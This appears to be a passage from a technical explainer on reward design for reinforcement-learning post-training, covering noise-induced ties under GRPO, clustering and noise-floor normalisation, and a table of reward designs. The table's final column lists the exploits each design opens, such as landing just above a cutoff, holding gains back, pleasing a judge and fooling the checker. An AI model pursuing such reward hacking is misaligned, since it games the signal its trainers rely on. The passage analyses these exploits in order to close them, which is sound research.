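The training process can treat two scores as equal if they differ by less than the scorer's noise, so that GRPO calculates no advantage from the difference. This matters even when the noise is no larger than the real differences. By the formula in *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment*, if the noise equals the spread of true scores in a group of eight, an answer one standard deviation from the mean gets an advantage with the wrong sign about one time in seven. Most answers lie closer to the mean and get the wrong sign more often.

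*Discretizing Reward Models* shows how to find such ties without retraining the reward model. The method scores each answer repeatedly while randomly switching off parts of the network, then uses the variation to group the scores into clusters. Every answer in a cluster gets the same reward. In controlled and more natural experiments, this led to less reward hacking and better policies than using the original scores.

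*Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) recommends the blunter approach of removing prompts whose images all receive similar scores. The cutoff for "similar" has to suit the reward model, because some models' scores vary more widely than others'.

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) also addresses noise, but proposes widening the gaps between scores instead of removing them. It argues that random errors average out over many groups. Averaging does not remove a consistent preference, such as the one for dark pictures, and wider gaps could strengthen it.

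Treating close scores as ties can still leave something to gain from a trivial improvement. If scores within 0.015 of each other count as equal, then 0.70 ties with 0.71 and 0.71 ties with 0.72, but 0.70 does not tie with 0.72. Sorting scores into clusters therefore requires a cutoff, which becomes a new pass mark. With clusters 0.05 wide, for example, 0.724 might round to 0.70 and 0.726 to 0.75.

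A gentler option is to divide by the group's standard deviation or the noise floor, whichever is larger. With a noise floor of 0.01, the best of four answers scoring 0.701 to 0.704 would get an advantage of 0.15 instead of 1.34, while a group with two failures and two successes would be unaffected. PAPO's formula already has a minimum divisor, but only to avoid dividing by zero. Raising it to the noise floor would be a small change and easy to test.

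### Combining the designs

The company could combine several of these designs for the program optimiser. A rewrite that fails any test would earn 0. Any other rewrite would earn the number of seconds it saves beyond 7.5, the minimum that covers the cost of reviewing it. The 99.9-second program would then earn 0 and the 60-second program 32.5. Averaging repeated timings would make rewards from lucky timings rare, and training without the division by σ would keep a reward of 0.1 small. The system would still learn nothing from a rewrite that saves 7 seconds, so the company might have to start with programs that are easier to speed up.

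The final table shows how each design affects the four ways a reward can overvalue small gains: a fixed payment per success, a jump at a cutoff, rescaling within a group, and a loop that keeps any better score.

| Design | What it closes | What it costs | New exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward equal to the gain, with a charge for losses | Fixed payment; cutoff | Needs a measure on which gains of every size have value | Flaws in the measure; near-ties under GRPO |
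| Reward for the gain above a margin | Fixed payment; cutoff; most of the keep-if-better route | Smaller real gains earn nothing | Holding gains back to claim them together |
| Pass/fail or a few levels | Most rescaling, if the levels are far apart | More ties and less signal as training goes on | Landing just above a cutoff |
| Separate comparison of right answers (PAPO) | None; it restores lost signal | A judge's score for every right answer | Pleasing the judge, with small differences magnified |
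| Sigmoid or log-sigmoid | Cutoff | Needs a well-chosen reference; less reward for excellence | Small gains near the reference; near-ties under GRPO |
| Gating | Rescaling in all-fail groups | Failed attempts teach nothing | Fooling the main checker; secondary rewards when all succeed |
| Reliability weighting | Rescaling, where the scorers disagree | A second score for every answer | Errors that both scorers share |
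| Ties below the noise floor | Rescaling of noise; keep-if-better, if the loop also rejects ties | Small real gains disappear | Crossing the line between two clusters |
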